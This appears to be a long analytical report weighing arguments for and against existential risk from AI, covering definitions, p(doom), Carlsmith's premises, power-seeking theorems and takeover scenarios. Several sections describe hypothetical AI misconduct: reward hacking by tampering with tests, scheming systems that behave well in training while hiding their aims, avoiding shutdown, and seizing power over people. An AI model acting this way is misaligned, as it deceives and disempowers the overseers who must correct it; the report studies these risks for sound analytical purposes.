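# The arguments for and against AI existential risk, and the case for precaution

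## What does it mean to call AI an existential risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's ability to decide its own future. People who have studied the question closely disagree widely about it. Some expect catastrophe if anyone builds machines far more capable than humans. Others consider the idea speculation that distracts from harms AI already causes. Many more cannot defend any particular estimate, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do.

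The worry is much older than today's AI systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine good enough at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough list of ways intelligent life on Earth could end suddenly, one place above an engineered virus. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* reached a wider audience. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction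 Statement Press Release* (2023). The general public joined the argument in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI backed him and a Pentagon official dismissed the claim. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, considered the resignation fairly ordinary and thought a year of startling AI results and security incidents had made people ready to listen.

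### Extinction and disempowerment

The 2023 statement mentions only extinction. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, which is presumably why people who agreed on little else could sign it. Bostrom's original concept of existential risk was broader. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and kept the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal, meaning that they either annihilate their victims or cripple them irreversibly. A Nazi-style world empire would not qualify if it lasted ten years, horrible as that would be, because humanity could eventually recover, but it might qualify if it lasted forever. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang", and used "crunch" for a future in which human life continues but its potential is permanently thwarted.

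An existential risk can be defined as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In the second case, called disempowerment, humanity survives but permanently loses the ability to decide what happens to it. This definition avoids most of the disagreement about what humanity ought to become, which arises when existential risk is defined in terms of humanity's "potential."

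Some papers define the term more narrowly. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes four outcomes: extinction, near-extinction (a population drastically reduced over thousands of years), loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and loss of control (machines hold political power but leave people considerable freedom in private life). It counts all of these as existential except loss of control alone. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the term mainly for extinction because, they argue, the present debate is mostly about extinction. Permanent machine rule that left people free in their private lives would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the plain definition above, but not under either of these two.

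"Loss of control" also has a milder meaning. According to a summary by ASIS International, a security professionals' association, the 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the phrase for a situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. An AI program that copied itself onto rented servers and took engineers a month to track down would fit that description, even if the only harm was financial.

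Both camps conflate these outcomes. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad. Permanent disempowerment is an answer, but the phrase doesn't name it. The phrase also obscures a disagreement, because many people would not consider life under machine rule as bad as the death of everyone they know. A listener who hears "extinction" will take any probability attached to the phrase as the chance of being killed.

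Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, was more careful that same week. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that in that case "most people could die" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). He presents the deaths as a possibility rather than an expectation, and he refers to most people, not everyone.

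The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a television host that he could stop worrying about Coxon's scenario. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) asked how a hostile superintelligence would bring about "the complete annihilation of the human species", and complained that nobody had given a sophisticated answer. That was a fair question to put to Coxon, who had talked about everyone dying. But existential risk also includes disempowerment, and humans could be very hard to exterminate and still lose control over their future. Conquerors have rarely needed to kill everyone they conquered. Marcus's argument about annihilation doesn't address that risk, though he also wrote that he does not believe machines are trying to take over, now or any time soon, which does bear on it.

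Swoboda and colleagues found the same loose use of terms elsewhere. In a 2023 article, Bengio appeared to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, criticising the focus on such dangers, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. The last term also implies that the danger is far off, which many people who worry about it would reject.

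### Training, misalignment and superintelligence

Most of the fear concerns misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. "Pursues" describes behaviour here, so a chess program pursues checkmate whether or not it is conscious.

Misalignment is easier to understand if you know how developers make these systems. They train a modern language model instead of writing rules for how it answers questions. They start with a network of many billions of adjustable numbers and run an enormous quantity of text through it. At each point the network predicts the next fragment of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. The resulting model has wide knowledge and imitates text very well, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, developers have the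 model answer questions or carry out whole tasks, and they score the results using human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The procedure then adjusts the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A score reflects only what the grader can see. A coding model can earn full marks by fixing the program, or by tampering with the tests so that a broken program passes. Researchers call the tampering reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the intended task. A subtler problem arises if one model gives true answers and another gives whatever answers the graders will like. As long as the graders can tell true from false, the two models earn identical scores, so developers cannot tell from the scores alone which one they have made. The difference appears only when the graders can no longer check the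 answers.

In Bostrom's simpler illustration from 2002, programmers tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. His programmers state a goal badly, whereas with present methods nobody quite states the goal, and if a system develops one, it comes from a great many scores. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a literature review, includes work arguing that misaligned behaviour could arise from this kind of reward-seeking. Disaster could also happen without misalignment if people did terrible things with an AI system that obeyed them perfectly.

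Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. A system that beats all mathematicians only at mathematics would not qualify. Some philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an objection, which they trace to David Chalmers, that intelligence may be a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale, so that "more intelligent than us" has no clear meaning. Defining superintelligence by performance on tasks avoids much of this problem, because one can compare results on each task without adding them up. Marcus accepts that superintelligence will presumably come, but says it has not come yet.

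The danger may not depend on AI being smarter than people. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as capable as a person, control large parts of the economy and weaponry. Conflict between these systems and humans could end in destruction.

### What a p(doom) measures

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count.

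Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom's paper still counts the test as having been an existential risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time. A p(doom) likewise depends on what the speaker knows, and it may reflect the speaker's ignorance more than the machines themselves. Axios noted that inside an AI lab a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it the way passengers would hear it from an aircraft maker.

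An estimate of p(doom), the probability of doom, means little unless the speaker names the outcome and the time span, and it helps to know whether the estimate assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, called this close to the 10% figure from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, but the survey asked a different question, about extinction "or similarly severe outcomes" following a loss of control. Cappelen and colleagues use p(doom) for an estimate that covers a few thousand years and includes outcomes that some humans survive, and they note that the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability. *Varieties of doom* declines to give any p(doom)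 in public before explaining that the word covers several morally different things.

### Complacency, doom and precaution

Complacency is the position that the risk is too small or too speculative to justify special action now. The name is pejorative, but the view can be reasonable. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in an interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues. She objected that the claim takes the focus off things that are important today. Someone can hold this view and still care a great deal about what AI does to people. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the warnings nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

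Doom is the position that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Its best-known statement is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As the "if" in the title implies, Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still choose not to build superintelligence, and they want an international halt, so their position is not fatalistic. Marcus found the book's extinction scenario unconvincing but credited the book as a call to arms.

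People who think AI is unlikely to cause extinction may still want it regulated or worry about other harms. In 2023 Marcus told the news agency AFP that he was not personally that concerned about extinction, but that he did worry about people building AI systems they cannot control well. Hürriyet Daily News carried the interview as *Human extinction threat ‘overblown’ says AI sage Marcus*. That spring he had urged a US Senate committee to set up a regulator. Swoboda and colleagues cite a *Nature* editorial of the same year that attacked doomsday talk partly on the grounds that it weakens calls for regulation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence unlikely, yet accepts that misuse of much weaker AI could cause mass death.

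The precautionary stance is that a credible but unquantified risk of irreversible catastrophe justifies protective action before anyone has proved the risk. It suits what decision theorists call deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model that would produce them. Precaution is a rule about what to do when people cannot agree on an estimate, so it is not a midpoint between complacency and doom and does not imply a middling p(doom). Someone who is certain of doom will want protective action, but someone who puts the risk at 1% may want it too.

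The rule also leaves a lot open. "Credible" has to exclude something, or every imaginable catastrophe would require a response, and "protective action" could mean anything from a duty to report accidents to a worldwide ban. Precaution also differs from multiplying small probabilities by large numbers of lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the 0.1%, and people don't have figures of that kind under deep uncertainty.

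### Layers of argument

Gowers, a Fields medalist, had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because, he explains, he did not know how worried he ought to be. In his October 2026 essay, he describes debates like this one as layered. The bottom layer consists of the arguments that jump to mind when someone first thinks about an issue. The next consists of the common rejoinders, followed by the rejoinders to those, and so on. Adapting his term "layer-1", this report calls an argument "first-layer" if it occurs to people before they have read the standard replies.

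He uses himself as an example. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which was never released, and mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks he offered little beyond the first layer of the argument. The usual reply is that wants in the human sense don't matter, since a chess program beats its opponent without any. A sceptic can answer that a chess program is a threat only in chess, and that nobody has shown that training produces systems that pursue one aim across very different situations. At that point the disagreement is about how training works, and evidence can bear on it.

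Much of the better writing on the subject is at these upper levels. A sceptic on the blog The Deep Dish listed the counterarguments to his own position, including that AI agents can be dangerous without survival instincts, and tried to answer them. In October 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander exchanged open letters, including Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

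Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hopes only that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons will see that replies exist and that they need to answer them. He is right to claim so little for his picture, because the number of layers shows only how much argument a claim has attracted. Clever people can keep producing replies on nearly any subject. A first objection may be correct, and the standard reply to it may be poor. Gowers compares the first-layer sceptic to a climate denier repeating a point that others refuted long ago. The comparison is imperfect, because the replies to climate denial rest on a large body of measurements, whereas many of the replies about superintelligence are arguments about machines that do not exist yet.

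The case for worry also rests on an assumption, that something much cleverer than people would end up in charge of them. This needs defending, even though it sounds obvious to many people on first hearing. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument for the danger and then looks for gaps in it, while cautioning that a gap "is not necessarily unfillable".

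## Why might AI systems take control against human wishes?

The usual argument that AI could take over starts from ordinary commercial motives. Companies save money if they can give an AI system a goal and leave it to work out the steps, so they have a reason to build systems that plan and act. Training can then leave a system with goals its developers didn't intend. Greater intelligence wouldn't correct the mistake, because a very capable system could have almost any goal. Most goals are easier to achieve with money, computing power and nobody able to interfere. If such systems were more capable than people and ran in enough copies, they might get those things over human objections.

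Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this danger with ordinary industrial disasters such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable system with conflicting aims would work against the people trying to contain it.

### The steps in more detail

Developers can reward the wrong thing. David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes the takeover argument, still gives examples of training going astray in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is fine. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored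 the chests. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a goal that led to good performance in training leads to unintended behavior in a new setting.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from a 2012 paper, a sufficiently intelligent system would not necessarily notice the error in its goals and adopt better ones, because more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A program built to lose at chess doesn't begin trying to win as it gets stronger, even if it learns everything there is to know about what people value in chess. But as Carlsmith notes, the thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Intelligence and decent goals might still go together in practice, perhaps because developers train for both, so the thesis doesn't establish how likely danger is.

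Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives", and Bostrom gave the standard statement four years later. A system that schedules ships and a system that proves theorems have unrelated aims, but both could do more with extra computers, and neither could continue its work after being shut down. If the thesis is right, developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving world domination out of the goals they choose. They would have to find a useful goal that power wouldn't help the system achieve, and such goals may be rare.

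### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy, but that need not be superintelligent. These systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

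| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
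| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The last row hardly matters under the definition used here, which counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. He instead defined existential catastrophe by how much of the future's value is lost, and he allowed a small chance that a future under AI control would turn out well.

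The row about alignment is the hardest to judge. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will meet, with whatever limits and monitoring they put around it. He thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many failures before release. But a system might hide its aims, developers might overestimate their control, and a company that fears losing a race might deploy a system it doesn't trust.

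Because the numbers multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. Raising the alignment row from 40% to 80% gives about 10%, and cutting it to 10% gives 1.3%. Carlsmith made his forecast in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and a reader today might consider the first two rows settled. Setting both to 100% gives 9.9%, even with the alignment row unchanged. Someone who is confident but not certain of every premise, and puts each row at 90%, gets 53% rather than 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note gives only the new total and doesn't show which premises he had revised.

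He acknowledges that his method may make the total too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the later ones as more independent than they are. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the total. As a check, he cut the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. The total is also a lower bound on the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070, since one could happen even if some of the premises are false. He also thinks the estimate could be too high, because specific stories about the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discusses this with already share his concern.

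A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the work, objected that 5% means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like "an awful lot of confidence". A sceptic finds 5% absurdly high for a story with so many parts. They disagree about which outcome to expect by default. Evidence for the individual premises might settle that disagreement, but multiplying their probabilities can't.

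### Goal-directed systems

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, doubts that companies want the kind of AI system that the argument depends on. That kind is a utility maximizer, which always takes the action that most increases some fixed measure of how good the outcome is. Such a system has reason to control most things, because most things give it some leverage over the outcome. But no physical system can do all the calculation this requires, so real systems only approximate it, some very loosely. For example, a thermostat pushes a room toward 68 degrees, and a better one might open and close the windows, but only a system much closer to a utility maximizer would found a mining empire to pay for a better-insulated house.

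Grace thinks systems low on that scale could do a great deal of useful work. A household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, each producing a set action in a particular position, might tidy the house reliably without ever looking for a cleverer way to do it. Customers may even prefer this, as employers often choose staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She imagines AI systems that plan and forecast like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider manipulating everyone's brains to do it.

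The best reply is that the argument doesn't need a perfect maximizer. Carlsmith deliberately avoids the notion and requires only systems that plan using an accurate picture of the world. Some humans have conquered continents despite being inconsistent and distractible. Grace herself says that people may not be very far along her scale but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming. In 2022 she described a possible economy in which customers mostly wanted systems such as GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output, but companies have since put enormous effort into agents that carry out long tasks on their own. So the premise that people will build planning systems looks safe. A narrower form of her doubt remains, because a system can plan very well within a job without pursuing the job's aim by every means available in every situation.

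### Counting possible goals

Some people expect that a capable planner would end up with the wrong goals simply because there are many more wrong goals than right ones. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form of this argument: if a process draws from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to AI, the argument is that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a superintelligence would probably have some other goal.

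Carlsmith applied this reasoning to "scheming" in a later report, *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards. To score well in training, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals, close to what the training rewards. A schemer can have nearly any long-term goal, because behaving well for now helps it get deployed whatever the goal is. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring systems that aren't scheming, and other things being equal, training should find a schemer.

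Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums of four-digit numbers, out of 100 million possible pairs. A network that has learned addition must give the correct answer for every other pair, while one that has only memorized the 992 answers can give any answer. The functions that fit the training examples and fail elsewhere therefore outnumber those that add correctly so heavily that standard high-precision software can't compute the ratio. By the counting argument's logic, practically every trained network should be useless on a new sum, yet trained networks do generalize to sums they haven't seen. Training avoids bad networks even though they are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance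 on anything else, and these lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely, because training doesn't pick networks at random. They conclude that scheming is very unlikely to arise spontaneously, with a chance of "perhaps 0.1% or less".

Defenders replied in the comments on the essay that a proper count gives more weight to simple possibilities, which training is much more likely to find. Simple functions generalize, so a weighted count correctly predicts that networks learn to add. It might still favour schemers, since "some goal or other" takes less to specify than the one goal the developers wanted. A commenter added that a schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is. This seems to me the strongest point on that side, and it doesn't depend on counting. A network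 that has only memorized sums fails on the first new one, but a competent schemer passes new tests too, so good test results are poor evidence about a network's aims.

Other evidence in the same discussion favours the critics. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to get the coin, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new training games.

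Belrose and Pope are right that counting alone can't produce a probability. But refuting a bad argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, so their figure of 0.1% doesn't follow. To support it, they need positive evidence that training avoids schemers, which they offer only briefly. For instance, they note that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which couldn't easily carry out the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This argument is weaker when a model can write out its intermediate steps and read them back. A system can also be misaligned without scheming, like the agent that collected keys, which wasn't hiding anything. The case for that sort of failure doesn't depend on the counting argument.

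### Small errors in values

No training process will give a system exactly the values its developers intended. Grace questions whether that has to be fatal. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. Some values must therefore be close enough to ours to be acceptable, and a system that had them would be harmless even though it was imperfectly aligned.

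Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile: leave out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, and the future that best satisfies the rest might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People might omit a whole component when writing down human values from memory, but developers don't train AI systems that way. Grace thinks a machine that learned her values as well as machines have learned faces might act on them better than she does.

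Language models seem to have learned a lot about human values. To illustrate a badly stated goal, Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, it refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do, since a system that didn't care about the patients could have learned to give the same answer.

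Grace's comparison with faces also leaves out the effect of searching hard for the best option. A face generator has to produce a typical face, while a powerful planner searches many possible actions for the one that rates best by its own standard. The more actions it considers, the more likely it is to find one that the standard rates wrongly. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital system that illustrates this problem. It generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans to choose from, they suggest, it will tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They use the example to argue that the system wouldn't plot to avoid lawsuits by hacking or blackmail. They may be right, but the plan it picks would still leave patients without surgery.

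Grace allows for one large exception. If training can produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share our values, its real values could be arbitrarily far from ours. Otherwise, the question is how close an AI's values have to be to ours and how close training gets them. Grace says that nobody knows how close is close enough. This is a good reply to anyone who moves straight from "imperfectly aligned" to "everyone dies", but it doesn't help someone judge whether a particular system is safe.

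### Useful power and the pursuit of power

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. Thorstad accepts the claim but questions the inference. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The takeover argument depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this catastrophic goal pursuit. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that a country can want power without wanting to obliterate every rival, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in those countries.

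A system also has little reason to take control unless its goals extend well into the future. Grace observes that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon accumulating resources for better chess.

The list of convergent goals may be shorter than Bostrom thought. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) discusses work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that if one assumes little about a system's designers, only a few tendencies follow: to keep options open, to preserve one's present goals, and to leave less of the future to chance. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second, arguing that an agent can pursue its goals rationally without preserving them.

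### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left or the right, or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that the agent cannot leave. The right-hand room has two states where the agent can stay indefinitely, and it can choose between them.

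They define the power of a state s as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent had no control over starting there. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state in the right-hand room from which the agent can choose either resting place has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

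The theorems then compare actions by taking any reward function and shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. If one action leads to a set of options that includes a copy of everything another action leads to, then under certain conditions the action with more options is better in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other action is. For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the highest in only six. A patient agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. The imbalance is far greater in Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities.

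So avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, in this sense of "most". Turner and colleagues proved this only for optimal policies in finite models, and trained systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated. They conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering anyone else. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, later extended the approach to many kinds of decision-making that fall short of optimal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar (2023) went further and argued that an agent with a learned goal that fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimize reward.

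Thorstad objects that shuffling the rewards ignores the designers' judgment. A count of all possible reward functions describes what would happen if people chose one without using any judgment, but developers do use some. In the later paper he compares the shuffle with a choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. If the values he places on the two outcomes were swapped, he would rob her. He could also commit many other crimes against her, so most rearrangements of his values favour some crime, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly escaped becoming a criminal.

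He also has a cleverer objection, which replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can wander around but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over entering either room. Anyone who accepts this should conclude that adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe. Most people will instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and no better than shutdown. That is surely the right response, but it abandons the assumption behind the prediction about shutdown, which is that the number of available states is a guide to what the agent will do.

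One can still defend the prediction by arguing that an agent trying to change something in the outside world has reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, because neither helps it do that. This is much closer to Omohundro's and Bostrom's original argument, and counting states adds little to it. But it assumes something about the agent's goal, and the theorems were appealing partly because they seemed to need almost no such assumptions.

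Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he says the claim may not predict much, since we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent that controls nearly everything can do nearly anything a less powerful agent could. Unfortunately, the exception covers the case people worry about most. Even in that case, moral scruples could keep a system from seizing power, if it has them.

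These criticisms apply mainly to the alignment row of Carlsmith's table, which already covers how hard it is to avoid building systems that seek power. A reader persuaded by Thorstad should lower that estimate, perhaps to the 10% that brings the total down to 1.3%. I don't think the criticisms justify an estimate near zero, because they show that the arguments for power-seeking are incomplete, which is all Thorstad claims.

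### Overpowering people

Even a system that sought power might fail to get it. People who expect it to succeed often point to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. Carlsmith considers the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. He puts more weight on the physical differences between brains and computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a computer's clock can run about ten million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and can't be copied, but developers can make as many copies of a capable AI system as they have hardware to run.

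Grace thinks this exaggerates what individual intelligence can do. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from a society that lets him use them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A somewhat superhuman system might therefore contribute a great deal to research without overtaking humanity, especially if its owners keep the proceeds and the law gives it no rights.

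That is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman machine would quickly take over, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large number of them would. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at using humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another, the abilities she credits for human success.

Carlsmith estimates a 40% chance that enormous damage would lead to full disempowerment, a figure that mostly reflects the chance that people would respond in time. He expects failures in weaker systems to serve as warnings, and points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power than they otherwise might have. The response could still fail if capabilities advanced too fast, or if safer systems cost more and careful companies lost business to careless ones. A misaligned system with long-term goals might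 also have reason to behave well for years after its release, until people could no longer correct it, so a long period without incidents would be weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

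## How could AI lead to catastrophe without turning against people?

An AI system could do exactly what people tell it and still contribute to a catastrophe. Terrorists might use it to make a weapon, or generals might let it decide when to fire back. Employers and governments might come to rely on it so heavily that they no longer need most people, who would then have little say in their own future.

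*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a short decision tree to sort the ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. The tree first separates intended deaths from unintended ones, then divides the intended cases by who held the intent to kill. The paper illustrates each of the five branches with a story.

| Who intended to kill? | What happens in the story |
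|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve |
| States | Automated armies answer each other's border violations until the fighting becomes a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company releases a pathogen during a conflict with governments |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds and then carry it out |
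| AI itself | AI systems seize power and eventually use people as raw material |

The tree covers every case because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and the last four rows include everyone and everything that might have intended it. Some events fit several rows, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each event to the first row that fits. They also count an event as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people but nearly everyone died as a result. A war between two countries that escalated that far would therefore count as intentional, even if neither government wanted to wipe out humanity.

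A complete list of possibilities doesn't show how likely any of them is. For example, one could make a complete list of types of alien invasion by dividing them according to whether the aliens meant harm. The first-row rule also makes the tree a poor guide to how much AI is to blame, since a war between two states would appear under "states" even if a misaligned system had provoked it. The tree covers only killing, so it leaves out falling birth rates and permanent disempowerment.

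Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that these stories have many steps, and that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. Someone who shows that AI could cause a terrible disaster still has to explain why the survivors, scattered across the world in very different conditions, could not adapt and recover.

### Biological and cyber attacks

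Few people want to kill on an enormous scale, and fewer still know how, but AI could provide some of the missing knowledge. Swoboda and colleagues describe the worries that AI might help experts design pathogens worse than any in nature and that it might give many more people access to what experts know.

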